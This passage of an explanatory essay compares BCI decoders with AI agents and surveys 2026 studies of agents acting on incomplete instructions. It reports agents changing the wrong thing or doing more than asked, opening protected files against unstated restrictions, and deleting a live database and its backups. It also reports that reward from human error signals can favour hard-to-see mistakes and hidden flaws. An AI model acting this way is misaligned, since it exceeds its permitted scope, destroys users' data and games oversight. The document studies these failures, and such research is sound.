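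### Is a perceived error a good reward?

Even with someone watching live, their neural response to a perceived error would be a questionable reward signal. The 12 people were responding to robot actions that violated their expectations, but people sometimes welcome unexpected actions. If a robot found a better route, it might provoke the same response at first and learn to avoid that route.

A reward of 1 − p also rewards the robot for every moment in which nobody perceives an error. An arm that hangs motionless could receive nearly all of this reward, and only the reward for success favors movement. This may partly explain why the arm became so cautious in the November study, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

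The reward is just as high when the observer misses an error. The man who has forgotten his first sleeping tablet would produce no error signal when the arm brought him a second, so training would reinforce the mistake. Over many trials, software could come to favour mistakes that are hard to see. Garber and colleagues cite earlier research that found this danger in training on human ratings. When raters can't see everything, such training can produce work that looks good but has hidden flaws.

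Kim, Shin and Lee's robot arm took longer routes than the one trained with dense rewards. Kim and colleagues see this as consistent with learning people's preferences, since people like a robot to keep clear of obstacles. But they compared its routes with a predefined path and did not ask anyone which route they preferred.

In an assistance game, the software would treat the same signal as evidence about the man's goal. A response to the arm's move towards the mug would lower the probability that he wants the mug, and the software could give the response less weight if he was looking away. *AssistanceZero* argues that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's payoff depends on what the person wants, not on the feedback they give. The approach requires a good model of how people respond, which is hard to build for any assistant and perhaps harder for one that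 reads noisy brain signals.

### What agents do with incomplete instructions

Language-model agents carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or clicking through websites. Several experiments in 2026 tested what these agents do when an instruction leaves something out.

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five combinations of agent software and model on 69 kinds of routine job, such as deleting old branches of code. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, ranging from fully explicit wording to vague references such as "the old one", and kept the correct action the same. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than the job required in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination. They were almost as likely to act when the instruction pointed to a shared live system, where a mistake could affect other people and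 might be permanent.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks with different kinds of information missing. The benchmark scored whether the agent completed the task and whether it also obeyed the task's restrictions, such as a ban on opening protected files.

| What the instruction left out | Task completed | Completed within the restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% |
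| The goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| The context, such as which source to use | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 0% |

The zero is partly due to the design, since an agent can't know about a rule that nobody has stated. But the agent could still have asked before opening something that looked private. The models were connected to their tools by four different programs. When instructions were incomplete, agents asked a question in about 9% to 11% of runs with three of these programs and in 27% with the fourth.

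In *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), agents asked questions even less often. They shopped or looked up videos for someone wearing a camera, and in 28 of the tasks the request could refer to more than one thing in view. Across six models that received the video as they worked, agents asked a question in only 3 of 168 attempts on these tasks, although they could have received a reply that made clear which thing was meant.

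Asking people what they want can make a large difference. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agents were told to clarify the requirements with a simulated client before writing any code. It also tested two models without a client and with the full requirements from the start.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
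|---|---|---|
| No contact with the client | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| Full requirements from the start | 75% | 71% |

Training can make agents ask clarifying questions more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions. But in *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as agents asked more questions, while the burden on the user grew.

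Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent that uses an assistance game to decide when to ask the user a question. The agent lists several things the user might mean and simulates the answer to a possible question under each. It then estimates how much the answer would improve its action, subtracts a penalty for asking, and compares the result with acting now. On household tasks with a simulated user, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences. An agent trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked also did worse, by about 6 percentage points.

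### A likely reading can replace the intended one

In a speech BCI, a language model can turn "can't" into "can" and leave no sign that it did. Coding agents can fail in a similar way. *ClarEval* (2026) identifies silent assumption as their most common failure when they have only one turn. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" some data may delete every incomplete row, and a user who meant something else may not notice that the rows are gone.

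Chen and colleagues describe a model that was misled by its own summary of a video. The video showed someone pouring peas into a jug, but DeepSeek's summary described dark green leaves. After the software replaced the older images with this summary, the model kept searching for spinach recipes. When it still had the original images, it switched to peas. A speech decoder that uses its own earlier guesses as context could be misled in a similar way.

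These cases support the idea that a strong prior can hide an override, but the parallel with BCIs is an inference. The effect is also harder to measure in assistants. Engineers can set the prior to zero in a speech decoder but not in an assistant, because the assistant's language model learned how to read requests and what people usually want in the same training.

### Right answers without understanding

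The accuracy of a BCI on cued targets doesn't show how well it follows goals that people choose for themselves. Similarly, an AI agent can produce the right result without finding out what the person meant. Chen and colleagues reviewed 78 successful runs on the tasks with more than one possible meaning. In 69 of them, the agent made its choice while at least two plausible meanings still called for different choices.

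GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded on 23 of the 28 tasks, whereas guessing between two equally likely meanings would give about 14, so its successes were probably not pure luck. It may have relied on what people usually mean, which doesn't help users who want something unusual.

Ji and colleagues conclude that scoring AI agents by task completion can overstate how safely they work alone. Huang and colleagues' results show this clearly. Their agents completed slightly more tasks when nobody mentioned the restrictions, but they broke the restrictions in every task they completed that way.

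### What a "yes" is worth

Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission prompts. That could mean that the agent nearly always proposes something sensible, or that people have stopped reading the prompts.

Suppose users want 90% of the proposed actions, and approve 95% of the ones they want and 75% of the ones they don't. They then approve 93% of all proposals, but a "yes" raises the probability that the user wanted the action only from 90% to 92%. With the payoffs from the letters example, waiting for approval is worth 6.3, compared with 6 for acting at once and 9 if the user caught every mistake. In the off-switch game, an assistant has a strong reason to wait only if people look at what they are approving.

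Users answer permission prompts before the agent acts. With BCIs, approval given afterwards is weaker evidence of what the person originally wanted, and the same may be true of assistants. But none of these agent experiments compared the goals users stated beforehand with what they approved afterwards, so for assistants this remains an inference. Researchers could test it by recording what people want, occasionally having the agent deliver something else, with participants' prior consent, and counting how often they accept the substitute.

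### Undo buttons and visible guesses

A coding agent can do permanent damage, unlike a stray cursor, which a user can correct in a second. Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent reportedly working on a test system deleted the live database and its backups.

As with BCIs, an agent has less need to ask when mistakes are easy to repair. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' agent calculated that asking first often brought no benefit when users could easily correct an answer afterwards.

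An undo option helps less if the agent has to decide what to undo. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek succeeded 73.5% of the time when the user changed the request while it was working, and 53.1% of the time when the user changed it after the work was finished. In 20 of the 26 tasks where only the late change caused a failure, DeepSeek had found a correct new answer but left extra items in place. For instance, it saved the video the user now wanted, on operating an iron, but also kept an earlier one on ironing T-shirts. A button that restores the whole earlier state would avoid this, if the user is able to press it.

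Showing the assistant's guess could prevent some mistakes. Li and colleagues had one copy of each agent answer questions about the client's requirements while another copy wrote the software. When an answer was wrong, the software met the requirement in 33.9% to 68.4% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 86.3% to 91.3% when the answer was right. A client who read the answers first could have caught many misunderstandings before the agent wrote any code. Some failures would remain, because for 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, the answer was right but the software still failed.

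Li and colleagues did not show these answers to clients, so the benefit is an inference. None of the studies varied only the size of the action, so none directly tested the claim that undo and visible guesses matter more for larger actions. That claim follows from the greater harm a mistake can do when the action is larger.

### Where assistants differ from BCIs

A decoder usually receives a noisy signal of a fairly definite intention, and more recording can make it clearer. The assistant receives every word of "clear out the old letters", but the request doesn't specify which letters. Rereading it adds no evidence, just as waiting doesn't help a decoder that produces the same outputs for two different goals. Thinking longer helps only if the answer is somewhere in the context. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort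 increased, which is worrying if the extra reasoning only makes a guess seem more convincing.

Most assistants can also ask users what they want much more easily than a BCI can. A typed reply takes a few seconds, so an assistant should usually be more willing than a BCI to ask rather than guess.

However, assistants work longer without feedback. A man steering an arm sees each movement and can send a new command almost at once. Li and colleagues' agents built whole programs with no further contact after the initial questions. In the original freelance conversations, an average of 69.2% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, so nearly a third came later. An assistant on a long job would need to check in again during the work.

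People can usually type "stop" to an assistant or close the program, but some BCI users can object only through the BCI. Some people also use an assistant through a BCI, as Bradford Smith did with Grok. If a user's speech decoder changed "I can't come on Friday" to "I can come on Friday", the assistant would receive a clear sentence and might book a train. If the decoder also passed on its second choice and how close the two were, the assistant could check with the user before paying for the ticket.
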